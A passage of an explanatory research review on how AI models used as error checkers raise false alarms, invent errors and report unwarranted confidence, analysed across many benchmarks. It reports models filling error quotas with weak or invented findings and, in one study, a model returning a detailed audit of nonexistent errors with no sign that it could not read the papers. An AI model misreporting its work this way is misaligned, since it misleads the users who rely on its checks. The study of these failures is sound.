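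In some of these cases, the model may not have detected the error. One example is the definition of demand paging, a way of managing computer memory in which blocks of data move from auxiliary storage to main storage only when a program needs them. The false version left out "to main storage". Opus accepted it, but its explanation described the data as moving into main memory. Opus may have detected the omission but still accepted the definition, or it may have filled in the missing words from background knowledge. A lower threshold would help only in the first case. In the second, the model would need to compare the words on the page with a full definition. Some of the shortened definitions are also close to acceptable, and Ejaz and colleagues concede that people might struggle with them too.

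Instructions can affect whether a checker reports the errors it detects. Fox and colleagues used a checker in their commercial work that was instructed not to treat missing content as an error. It flagged 16.4 percent of notes with a missing fact. Deleting that instruction lowered the rate to 13.1 percent, but telling the checker to report missing facts raised it to 25.6 percent. The false-alarm rate was 12.1 percent with all three versions.

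A system can also discard a finding after the model has made it. When Fox and colleagues averaged the verdicts on all the facts in a note, one absence among about 38 facts hardly changed the result. Clean notes averaged 95.3 percent of the facts, and notes with a missing fact averaged 92.9 percent. With the threshold set to flag 2.1 percent of clean notes, averaging caught 7.6 percent of the faulty notes. Using the same verdicts to flag any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6 percent, at the same false-alarm rate.

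## When do models report errors that are not there?

Material known to be correct gives the clearest evidence about false alarms. The rate of false alarms varies widely between models, even when they get the same material and instructions.

In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering*, Pusch, Courtiol and Conrad (2026) gave five models 90 queries for a database of films, actors and critics. Fifteen were correct, and 75 had a planted fault, such as a search for films that a person "likes to eat".

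| Model | Faulty queries flagged | Correct queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 68% | 47% (7 of 15) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85% | 33% (5 of 15) |
| o1-preview | 88% | 7% (1 of 15) |
| o3-mini | 77% | 0% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 89% | 0% |

The prompt for each model was to explain the query and mention anything wrong with it. It included examples of faults, such as relationships that point the wrong way, but did not state that the query had one. Two models never raised a false alarm under this prompt, so listing possible faults doesn't make every model report one that isn't there. However, all five models are old, and the sample is too small to rank them. The differences in false alarms were not statistically significant, and a model with none in 15 queries could still have a true rate of 20 percent.

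*MedPhysBench* has more correct items and newer models. In one of its tests, 12 models received the data for a medical-physics calculation and a colleague's final result, but not the colleague's working. The five best checkers rarely raised false alarms, but the other seven flagged between 11 and 85 percent of the correct results. Some of those seven did much better when they also received the working. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, flagged 39 percent of correct results without it and 5 percent with it.

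### Mistakes in the checker's own working

A checker that is given only a result has to redo the calculation, and if it makes a mistake, a correct result will look wrong. This happened in a follow-up test in *MedPhysBench*, where the task was to calculate how much radiation a machine should deliver in a treatment. The machine's output had been measured slightly farther from the source than the point being treated, so the calculation needed a correction for distance. Leaving out the correction makes the answer 3 to 6.5 percent too high.

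Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out the correction in all 20 of its own calculations. When checking results, it flagged 19 of 20 correct ones as errors, each time proposing the figure without the correction. It also accepted all 20 results that lacked the correction. The same misconception therefore caused both the false alarms and the missed errors, and a different reporting threshold would not have fixed it.

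Knowing the right method didn't always stop a model from inventing errors. Claude Opus 5.5 included the correction in all 20 of its own calculations, but it flagged six of the 20 correct results, and in five of those six it proposed a figure without the correction. The test covers only one calculation, chosen after the main results had pointed to it, so it shows that this cause exists but not how common it is.

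In the main test, Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and gpt-oss-120b together raised 71 false alarms on bare results, and each one came with a wrong replacement figure. The models were therefore not just being cautious about results they couldn't verify.

### Blaming the wrong passage

A checker can also be right that a text contains an error but identify the wrong part as the error. In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) collected 1,001 highly rated answers from r/AskScience, a science forum on Reddit. A language model altered each answer by reversing a statement or replacing a term, and people checked the results. One altered answer about ageing refers to mistakes in copying a cell's RNA, where the original said DNA.

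In one task, models had to name the wrong terms in an altered answer. Wang and colleagues analysed 5,826 wrong replies and found that 61 percent pointed to something unrelated to the real error. In 91 percent, the passage the model named did not overlap with the error at all. They call this the "salient distractor" problem, and think the models pick terms that stand out, such as a technical word, without working out whether they are wrong.

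The figures show that the models often pointed to the wrong place, but not why. Technical terms and names made up only about 21 percent of the wrong replies, while general phrases made up 35 percent. There is also no comparison with random guessing. The answers average more than 130 words and the wrong term is usually short, so a phrase chosen at random would rarely overlap with it.

The prompt may explain many of the wrong replies. The models were told that the answer contained wrong terms and were asked to list them, so a model that had found none could only guess. Such a guess is a hallucination rather than a false alarm. It is therefore still a conjecture that models are more likely to report false errors in conspicuous passages.

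In a separate task that did include unaltered answers, the models had to say whether each answer was correct. The published precision and recall imply the false-alarm rates below, assuming equal numbers of altered and unaltered answers. The last two columns give the measures of discrimination and threshold used earlier.

| Model | Altered answers flagged | Unaltered answers flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
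| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 55% | 1.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 33% | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 41% | 18% | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The false-alarm rates differ mainly because the models had different thresholds for marking an answer wrong. Llama marked more than half of the unaltered answers wrong, but it was the best of the three at telling altered answers from unaltered ones. Some of these alarms may have been justified, since a popular answer on Reddit can still contain a mistake.

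### Telling the checker how many errors to expect

Some requests presume that the text has errors. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) tested how such requests affect six models, using 123 four-sentence passages from essays by learners of English. A human annotator had found three to seven grammatical errors in each passage.

Each model checked every passage with five prompts. One prompt asked whether the text had any errors, and another stated that it had some. The other three gave an exact number of errors, which was correct in one prompt, two too high in another and two too low in the third. The table shows how many more errors, on average, each model reported than the annotator did, with a minus sign where it reported fewer.

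| Model | Asked if there are errors | Told there are errors | Correct number | Two too high | Two too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 2.0 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 2.0 | −1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 1.9 | −1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.1 | −2.3 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.8 | −2.7 | −2.8 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

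The GPT and Claude models reported almost exactly as many errors as the prompt said there were. When the number in the prompt rose by four, from low to high, their counts rose by 3.3 to 3.7. The two Gemini models' counts barely changed, and they were too low with every prompt.

Just telling the models that the text had errors changed each model's average by less than one. This is weak support for the idea that presuming an error leads to false findings, and the comparison was not quite neutral, because every prompt already included an instruction to list every grammatical error found.

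A prompt that overstates the number of errors doesn't always make a model report more. GPT-5.4 reported 7.3 more errors than the annotator when it could choose how many to report, but only 2.0 more when the prompt overstated the number by two. The stated number worked as a quota, which could raise or lower the number reported.

### Right totals, wrong errors

A model told how many errors to expect can report that many without finding the right ones. In one passage, the annotator marked four errors, including "theirselves". When asked whether there were any errors, GPT-4o reported only "theirselves". When told there were six, it reported "theirselves" again and added five findings that matched none of the annotator's other errors. Four were about spaces before punctuation marks, and one was about an article before "depression".

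Yang used this kind of case to show the weakness of scores that compare only totals. With such a score, findings count as correct until they outnumber the errors in the answer key. GPT-4o's first reply therefore counts as one correct finding and three misses, an F1 of 0.4. The second counts as four correct findings and two false ones, an F1 of 0.8. The score doubled even though the model found no more of the errors and its precision fell from 100 to 17 percent.

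The five extra findings may not all have been inventions. Yang describes the spaces as nonexistent, but the data set stores punctuation marks as separate items, so the text the model received may have had spaces before them. Claude Haiku 4.5 also reported odd spacing in another passage, when the prompt gave no number. If the spaces were there, GPT-4o reached six by reporting formatting it had ignored the first time.

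The quota can also make a model leave out real errors. Haiku reported 11 errors in that other passage when the prompt gave no number, but only two when the prompt said there were two. It left out the misspelling "intesively", for example.

Yang repeated the test on 83 passages and also had the models write out a corrected text. A program scored their edits against those of two human annotators, weighting precision more than recall. Telling the models the correct number of errors raised their score for totals by 0.22 on average but their score for edits by only 0.04, which suggests that they mostly got better at matching the number rather than at finding the errors.

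The extra findings also seem to have been worse than the rest. When Yang scored the models' descriptions of the errors, the GPT and Claude models did 0.09 to 0.11 better with the low number than with the high one. This would be expected if they reported their best candidates first and then filled the quota with weaker ones. In the test with corrected texts, three of the four did better with the low number.

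The experiment shows that a stated number changes what these four models report. It doesn't show whether the models treated the number as a fact or as an instruction. Every passage contained errors, so the study can't show how many the models would have reported in a text without any.

### Asking for an explanation and a fix

A request can encourage false findings without specifying how many errors to find. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave models correct and faulty versions of short programs and asked whether each met a written requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for a corrected program if the answer was no. The table shows how often the models rejected correct programs from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

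| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 59% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 34% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 23% | 34% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 87% | 84% |

All five models rejected more correct programs with the longest prompt than with the shortest, but the increase was much larger for GPT-4o than for most of the others. GPT-4o's false rejections rose from 43 to 120, though it also caught the four faulty programs that it had accepted with the shortest prompt. Its d′ fell from about 2.6 to 2.1, so the longer prompt made it more likely to reject programs but no better at telling correct ones from faulty ones.

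The longer prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation. A model that followed this order can't have changed its verdict because of faults it noticed while explaining. The request for an explanation and a fix must itself have made a "no" more likely.

The reason for this is less clear. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) attributes the effect to a bias towards assuming that defects exist. The results are also consistent with another explanation, that the model tends to give answers that fill every part of the requested format. In the longest prompt, only a "no" calls for an explanation and a corrected program, while a "yes" leaves both parts empty.

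Jin and Chen also sorted the explanations for 4,190 false rejections. Nearly half were claims that the program's logic was wrong, often without an input that would make it fail. Another 14 percent relied on a requirement that was not in the task. A document checker can easily make a similar mistake by faulting a paper for omitting something outside its scope. But papers and financial reports are much longer than these programs, so the size of the effect may differ.

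### Errors in passages that don't exist

The earlier cases involved real text, but in *When Auditors Fabricate*, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro reported errors in passages that did not appear in the papers. Parekh and colleagues planted three errors in each of 150 papers on supply chains and medicine: a misspelling, such as "efficency"; a reversed claim, such as "robust" changed to "fragile"; and an absurd phrase, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain".

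They then gave the model links to 60 of the papers and asked it to find the planted errors.

| Papers | Planted errors | Found |
|---|---|---|
| One supply-chain paper | 3 | 0 |
| One medical paper | 3 | 3 |
| A batch of seven supply-chain papers | 21 | 15 |
| A batch of three medical papers | 9 | 3 |
| Six batches of eight papers | 144 | 4 |

The model found 3 of 6 errors in single papers and 18 of 30 in the small batches, but only 4 of 144 in the large ones. It returned the table requested in the prompt, with a page number, the supposed original wording and a reason for each invented error, and no indication that anything had gone wrong. The invented errors included "telepathic squirrel", "flying pancake" and "pogo stick equation", none of which appears in any of the papers.

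The invented errors resemble the planted phrases, which suggests that the model produced the kind of answer it was asked for. It does not seem to have copied phrases from the earlier batches. "Dolphin choir" was the absurd phrase in 29 of the 48 papers in the large batches, so if the model had repeated it for every paper, it would have matched far more planted errors than it found.

Parekh and colleagues describe the result as a collapse with batch size, but the model found 15 of 21 errors in a batch of seven papers, and the large batches had only eight each. One extra paper is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The total workload might explain it if all six batches were part of one conversation, but the paper doesn't say whether they were.

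It is also possible that the model never received most of the text. It had to fetch every paper through a link, and a fetch can appear to succeed without returning anything useful. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) compared simple fetches with a full browser and found that the simple fetch returned nothing usable for 11.4 percent of the pages where the browser got the main content. That rate is too low to explain the collapse if each fetch fails independently. But all the papers came from one online collection, so a single problem could have blocked many at once.

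In one reply, the model reported "disco dance" where the planted phrase was "volcano dance", which suggests that some of the text did reach the model. Parekh and colleagues think it reconstructed the phrase from part of the context, though a single near match could also be a coincidence.

Either the model received the papers and lost track of what was in them, or it never received them and wrote a detailed audit anyway, when it should have reported that it couldn't open them. The results can't show which happened because the study used links throughout. Parekh and colleagues suggest repeating the study with the same batch size but with the text placed directly in the prompt.

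The other results are also uncertain, because the study tested one model with one run per batch. On the single supply-chain paper, the model missed all three planted errors and reported six other errors. Nobody checked whether those six were invented or were real mistakes in the original paper.

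## Do stronger models invent more errors than weaker ones?

Some stronger models invent more errors than weaker ones and some invent fewer, depending partly on what makes them stronger. A model can be stronger because it is larger, because its developer trained it to reason at length before answering, or because it is newer and better in several ways. In the available tests of document checking, reasoning mostly reduced the number of invented errors, and size made little consistent difference. Some newer models, though, reported many more nonexistent errors than older ones.

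"More" can mean that a model invents more errors per document, or that invented errors make up a larger share of its failures. Li and colleagues seem to have meant the larger share in their ScholScan paper.

### In 2023, the strongest model reported very little

The earliest results are the opposite of ScholScan's. *ContraDoc*, by Li, Raheja and Kumar, introduced the collection of self-contradicting texts that Tan and colleagues later used, and tested four models from 2023 on it. When the models only had to say whether a text contradicted itself, GPT-4 detected 8 percent of the faulty texts with a precision of 97 percent, which works out to about one false alarm in 445 clean texts. Llama 2 detected 38 percent of the faulty texts but also flagged about 37 percent of the clean ones, so its answers were little better than chance.

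In a second test, a model that answered "yes" also had to quote the contradictory sentences. The table shows the outcomes as percentages, calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Target error found | Hallucination | Omission | Clean texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.6 | 2.8 | 61.6 | 5.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.8 | 24.2 | 59.0 | 25.8 |
| PaLM 2 | 33.7 | 48.5 | 17.8 | 75.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.8 | 81.6 | 4.6 | 97.7 |

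GPT-4 was the strongest of the four models and hallucinated far less than the others. Hallucinations made up 4 percent of its failures, compared with 95 percent of Llama 2's. PaLM 2 found almost as many of the errors as GPT-4, but it also flagged three-quarters of the texts that had no errors.

A study of shorter texts found a similar pattern across 12 models. For *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) collected 900 answers written by GPT-4 and Llama 2, and experts marked each one as right or wrong. They measured the models' strength by their ratings on a website where people vote between pairs of chatbot replies. When the models checked GPT-4's answers, those with higher ratings had higher precision but lower recall.

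The difference was large on one task, in which models looked for mistakes in GPT-4's assessments of whether a passage supported each part of a claim. Llama 2 70B flagged 83 percent of the wrong assessments, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 85 percent of the right ones. A version of GPT-4 from January 2024 flagged 12 percent of the wrong assessments and about 1 percent of the right ones. Llama 2 still had a far higher F1 (69.9 against 20.8) because most of the assessments were wrong, so a checker could get a high F1 by flagging nearly everything.

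GPT-4 may have missed so many errors partly because they were its own. On the same task, it flagged 55 percent of Llama 2's wrong answers. But Claude 3 Opus, which hadn't written any of the answers, also missed more than 60 percent of GPT-4's errors on each of the three tasks.

Kamoi and colleagues also read a sample of the explanations. When the weaker, open models correctly said that an answer contained an error, they often gave a wrong reason. A yes-or-no score doesn't count these invented findings.

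### GPT-4o flagged far more of the same texts

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, was much more likely to report contradictions than GPT-4. The table compares GPT-4's results from the second test with the results Tan and colleagues got from GPT-4o with direct prompting.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Target error found | 35.6% | 53.6% |
| Hallucination | 2.8% | 22.7% |
| Omission | 61.6% | 23.7% |
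| Hallucinations as a share of failures | 4% | 49% |
| Clean texts flagged | 5.5% | 39.9% |

GPT-4o found 50% more errors, but it hallucinated eight times as often and flagged seven times as many clean texts. Invented errors also made up a larger share of its failures.

Most of the change was in the reporting threshold. The threshold measure c fell from 0.95 for GPT-4 to −0.23 for GPT-4o, which means GPT-4o needed much less evidence to answer "yes". Its d′ was also lower, at about 1.0 compared with 1.3 for GPT-4, but this doesn't prove it was worse at telling faulty texts from clean ones, because d′ can overstate a cautious checker's ability.

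The two research teams also used different prompts, which could explain part of the gap. GPT-4's detection rate rose from 8 percent to about 38 percent when it had to quote evidence as well as give a verdict. A fair test would give both models the same prompt.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 on medical notes

*A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models with the same instructions on the same 925 short medical notes. Of these, 475 had one planted error and 450 had none. In one example from the collection, the diagnosis is a narrowed heart valve, but the patient's symptoms indicate a disease of the heart muscle.

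Each prompt included ten worked examples, which the researchers chose either at random or for their similarity to the note. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 were almost equally accurate at detecting whether a note had an error. With random examples, GPT-5 was right on 71.1 percent of the notes and GPT-4.1 on 71.2 percent. With similar examples, the figures were 74.1 and 72.9 percent.

Despite this near tie, the two models failed in very different ways. Ahmed and colleagues published false-alarm rates only for GPT-4.1, but GPT-5's can be calculated from its overall accuracy and its detection rates for each type of error. The table gives the counts with similar examples.

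| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Target error found (of 475) | 296 | 412 |
| Hallucination | 23 | 39 |
| Omission | 156 | 24 |
| Hallucinations as a share of failures | 13% | 62% |
| Clean notes flagged (of 450) | 95 | 216 |

The method gives GPT-4.1 a false-alarm rate of 21.1 percent, exactly as published, so the figure of 48 percent for GPT-5 should be reliable.

GPT-5 failed on about a third as many faulty notes as GPT-4.1, but hallucinations made up a much larger share of those failures. Li and colleagues described this pattern in ScholScan. The number of hallucinations also rose, though only from 23 to 39. False alarms on clean notes increased much more, to over twice GPT-4.1's number.

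Even so, GPT-5 was probably better at telling faulty notes from clean ones. Its d′, which measures this ability, was 1.7, compared with 1.2 for GPT-4.1. If the evidence from faulty and clean notes forms curves of equal width, GPT-5 could have used a higher threshold that flagged 21 percent of clean notes and about 81 percent of faulty ones. GPT-4.1 flagged 67 percent of the faulty notes.

Without a higher threshold for flagging errors, a stronger model can waste more time than a weaker one when few notes are faulty. If a false alarm wastes 10 minutes and a miss wastes 90, as assumed earlier, and 50 of 1,000 notes are faulty, GPT-5's mistakes would waste about 80 hours and GPT-4.1's about 58, while using no checker would waste 75. If 500 were faulty, GPT-5's mistakes would waste about 78 hours and GPT-4.1's about 264.

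Some of GPT-5's alarms may have been reasonable. In an earlier study, two physicians independently reviewed 242 of the notes and agreed only 69 percent of the time on whether a note had an error. A note marked clean in the answer key may therefore contain something a careful doctor would question. GPT-5 is also both newer than GPT-4.1 and trained to reason at length, so the comparison can't show which difference lowered its threshold.

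### Reasoning and size in financial documents

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, which isolates the effect of reasoning. Its benchmark, FinED-Bench, has 973 Chinese financial documents with 4,123 planted errors, such as a date of 30 February or a growth rate that conflicts with a table. The researchers also made an English set of 56 documents.

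For every 100 planted errors, the table shows how many each model found and how many unmatched findings it made. The second figure is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Chinese: found | Chinese: unmatched | English: found | English: unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 19 | 100 | 25 | 156 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 34 | 35 | 38 | 59 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 15 | 15 | 25 | 21 |
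| Qwen3-14B, reasoning off | 29 | 87 | 38 | 184 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning on | 38 | 36 | 42 | 47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17 | 59 | 20 | 69 |
| GPT-4o | 67 | 111 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 50 | 37 |

Turning on reasoning more than halved the number of unmatched findings in all four comparisons, and the models also found more of the planted errors. A higher reporting threshold alone can't produce both changes. Reasoning also made GPT-5.2 reject fewer correct definitions in the software-terminology test by Ejaz and colleagues.

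The type of reasoning training also seems to matter. The Qwen3-8B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning reported the fewest unmatched findings in the table, but it found no more errors than the standard version with reasoning off.

Model size had no consistent effect. With reasoning on, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 reported about as many unmatched findings as the 8-billion one in Chinese and fewer in English. With reasoning off, it reported fewer in Chinese and more in English. Kamoi and colleagues' results for Llama 2 are also mixed. Their precision and recall figures for GPT-4's answers imply that the larger Llama 2 model flagged fewer correct answers than the smaller one on two tasks and more on the third.

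GPT-4o found by far the most errors in the Chinese documents and also made the most unmatched findings. In one case, it called "2025" an impossible date in a sentence about a company's first-quarter 2025 report. Its reported recall may be too high because GPT-4o also wrote the planted errors and helped filter them. Some of its published percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of errors in the full set, so He and colleagues may have tested it on a different sample.

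GPT-5 seems much less prone to inventing errors in financial documents than in the medical notes. It found half of the planted errors in the English documents, more than any other model on that set, and reported about three findings that matched no planted error for every four that did. The prompt for financial documents listed and defined 15 kinds of error, which may have reduced reports of other kinds. But the benchmark has no clean documents, so GPT-5's false-alarm rate on this kind of text is unknown.

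An unmatched finding on FinED-Bench is not necessarily an invented error. To match, a finding had to quote the faulty sentence and assign the right type of error. GPT-4o flagged a waste incineration figure given in "square meters per day", but labeled it a format error instead of a unit error, so the finding did not match. The documents may also have contained natural errors. He and colleagues counted an average of 3.7 errors per document in 50 real financial documents that they used for comparison.

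Human results suggest that natural errors explain only a small part of the unmatched findings. Two finance students checked 100 documents from the benchmark, and about 84 percent of the errors they reported matched the answer key. If the documents had contained many other noticeable errors, the students would have reported many of those too, and their precision would have been lower.

### Wrong answers about computer code

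Studies of question answering can show whether stronger models give more false answers in general, but they are weaker evidence about document checking, because a document may have no errors while a question usually has an answer.

*RubberDuckBench* (Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 models 15 questions about real software projects. Three of the researchers graded every answer by hand and agreed closely. OpenAI's o3 had the fifth-highest score but gave false information on 10 of the 15 questions. DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 scored lower but gave false information on seven each, and most of the points they lost were for omissions.

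The results for o3 fit the idea that stronger models invent more errors, but Grok 4 had the highest score and gave false information on six questions, the fewest of any model. Qwen3 Coder, one of the lowest-scoring models, lost the most points for false statements. With 15 questions, a difference of three or four between models could easily be due to chance.

The scoring also favored models that invented less. One question asked about the difference between two ways of looking up an entry in a table. An answer lost one point if it didn't mention that the program never looks up a missing entry, but two points if it warned that it might. These unequal penalties partly explain the link between high scores and few false statements.

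### Wrong answers from memory

Earlier research on question answering found a similar pattern to ScholScan. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared models of different sizes and generations from three families. The larger and more heavily trained models avoided fewer questions, and more of their failures were plausible but wrong answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that training models to reason made them 24 percent worse, on average, at declining to answer when they should.

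More recent figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its AA-Omniscience benchmark consists of difficult factual questions, and a model may reply that it doesn't know. The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all replies that aren't correct. Like the ScholScan figure, this is a share of failures, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers a user will see.

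The number of wrong answers per 100 questions, W, follows from the accuracy A and the hallucination rate h:

W = h × (100 − A)

In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, Grok 4 had an accuracy of 39 percent and a hallucination rate of 64 percent. It therefore gave about 39 wrong answers per 100 questions, which is 64 percent of the 61 it did not get right.

For some recent models, the published figures are the hallucination rate and a net score, N, which is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones per 100 questions. Since A = N + W, the formula becomes:

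W = h × (100 − N) / (1 + h)

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11 percent, so it gives about 5 wrong answers per 100 (0.11 × 46 / 1.11). The same formula applies to Claude Opus 5.5, which has a net score of 48 and, according to figures Artificial Analysis published in October 2026, a hallucination rate of 50 percent.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
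|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 81% | 49 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39% | 64% | 39 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 69% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 17 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 59% | about 20 or fewer |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | 11% | 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 4% | 4 or fewer |

The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is an estimate. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate. That would make GPT-6.2 Astra at least as accurate as Claude Opus 5.5, which reached 66 percent at one setting. If so, GPT-6.2 Astra gave at most about 20 wrong answers per 100.

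Claude Fable 5.1 has a slightly higher hallucination rate than Grok 4 but gives little more than half as many wrong answers, because it answers far more questions correctly. The real improvement is probably larger, since the current version of the benchmark leaves out questions that had become too easy.

The newest models therefore give fewer wrong answers than the leading models of 2025, but they differ greatly in how often they guess. When the most accurate models in the table don't give the right answer, they give a wrong one at least half the time. Gemini 4 Carbon is less accurate than Claude Fable 5.1 but gives less than a quarter as many wrong answers.

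A developer can also change this behavior quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate at maximum effort was 51 percent, down from 92 percent for its predecessor, while its accuracy rose only modestly. A weak model can have a low hallucination rate too. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1 percent, so it must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer.

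### The case for each answer

The medical notes provide the best evidence that stronger models invent more errors. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 checked the same notes, including hundreds without errors, with the same instructions. GPT-5 found many more of the errors but raised more than twice as many false alarms, and hallucinations were a much larger share of its failures. The change from GPT-4 to GPT-4o on ContraDoc went in the same direction, though the prompts differed.

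The best evidence that greater ability doesn't lead to more invented errors comes from the Qwen3 experiment, because only the reasoning changed. Both sizes of the model made far fewer unmatched findings with reasoning on. The five best checkers in *MedPhysBench* also combined very high detection rates with few false alarms.

These results are compatible if a model's ability to find errors and its readiness to report them can change separately. GPT-5 seems to have been better than GPT-4.1 at recognizing faulty notes, but also more likely to flag sound ones. On this reading, a larger share of hallucinations is common among recent strong models because they rarely report no errors. Stronger models do not always invent more errors per document, so that number has to be measured for each model and task.

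Few of the studies can settle how much of the apparent invention is real, because people seldom checked the findings themselves.

| Study | Meaning of "stronger" | Task | Did stronger models invent more? | Did people check the inventions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScholScan | Higher score | Errors in scientific papers | Larger share of failures; number unclear | No |
| Li, Raheja and Kumar | Leading model of 2023 | Contradictions in texts | No, fewer and a smaller share | No, but people checked the texts |
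| Tan and colleagues, compared with GPT-4 | Newer | Contradictions in texts | Yes, more and a larger share | No, but people checked the texts |
| Kamoi and colleagues | Higher user ratings | Errors in short answers | No, higher precision | Experts labeled the answers; the researchers read some explanations |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Newer, with reasoning | Errors in medical notes | Yes, more and a larger share | No, but clinically trained people planted the errors |
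| He and colleagues | Reasoning on | Errors in financial documents | No, far fewer unmatched findings | No |
| He and colleagues | Larger | Errors in financial documents | No consistent effect | No |
| Mohammed and colleagues | Higher score | Questions about code | Mixed | Yes, every answer |
| Artificial Analysis | Newer | Factual questions | Fewer wrong answers than in 2025; share varies widely | No, scored against known answers |

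## Why would a more capable model be more confident when it is wrong?

Li and colleagues called the stronger models' hallucinations in ScholScan "overconfident" without measuring confidence, which can mean several things. Suppose a checker wrongly reports that the 2021–2022 total in the school district's table should be 5,113. It has given an answer when it could have reported nothing. Its wording may also be assertive, such as "this total is wrong" instead of "this total may be worth checking". If the user asks for a probability, the checker may state 95 percent. And if the user repeats the check ten times, the same false finding may appear in all ten replies, which researchers call agreement or consistency.

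A model can be confident by one measure and not by another. A checker might report dozens of errors but give each a low probability, or it might use assertive wording for a finding that appears in only one run out of ten. Another measure, used in some studies, is the probability that the model computes for a verdict, which can differ from the probability it writes when asked.

### Confidence in tests of error checking

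*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* made an early attempt to measure confidence in document checking with its benchmark, SPOT. Ten models available in spring 2025 looked for 91 known errors in 83 papers. The best, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1 percent and a precision of 6.1 percent. Son and colleagues called the models poorly calibrated, but they measured only how consistently each model found the known errors across eight runs on every paper. The models seldom found the same error again. Because the measure covers only real errors, it can't show how confident the models were in errors they invented.

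One run of o3 found 18 percent of the errors, and four runs found 38 percent. Four runs would have found 56 percent if they had been independent and every error had been equally easy to find.

Reports could be worded assertively even when agreement was low. In one chemistry paper, o3 flagged a mismatch between the stated best acid concentration, 0.006 to 0.016 moles per litre, and the 0.2 the researchers had used. Its report ended, "Internal inconsistency invalidates the universality of the claimed optimum." An expert found no inconsistency, because the lower figures describe the final mixture and the higher one describes the acid before mixing.

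A model's stated confidence can be almost the same for every verdict. Warr, Anthony and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, asked three general models whether each report's conclusion matched its findings, and how sure they were on a scale from 1 to 5. More than 99 percent of the ratings were 4 or 5, and none was below 3. Yet the best of these models, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 14 percent of the unaltered reports even with its best prompt. Still, verdicts with higher ratings were generally more accurate.

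Warr and colleagues also trained small models for this one task. One with 15 million parameters flagged only 5.8 percent of unaltered reports, and the small models' verdict probabilities were better calibrated than the large models'. The small models had the advantage of training on the same kinds of planted error they were tested on, but good calibration evidently doesn't require a large model.

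A model's stated confidence may depend mostly on which company made the model. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), models from three companies graded 153 assignments and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Claude averaged 60, GPT 77 and Gemini 88, and each model's ratings hardly varied. Higher confidence was never associated with smaller marking errors.

The most detailed recent figures come from *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* by Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), who asked six models whether texts contained a particular kind of error, such as a contradiction or a claim that the source didn't support. Five were decision models, which choose from a fixed list of verdicts and return a probability for each. The sixth, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, is an ordinary language model that wrote down its own probabilities. The table compares Sol with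 GPT-6 Luna, which served as one of the decision models. The counts of wrong verdicts and Sol's accuracy at high confidence are approximate, calculated from the published rates.

| | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts with at least 90% confidence | 88% | 65% |
| Share of wrong verdicts that had at least 90% confidence | 69% | 47% |
| Wrong verdicts per 100 | about 20 | about 32 |
| Wrong verdicts per 100 with at least 90% confidence | about 14 | about 15 |
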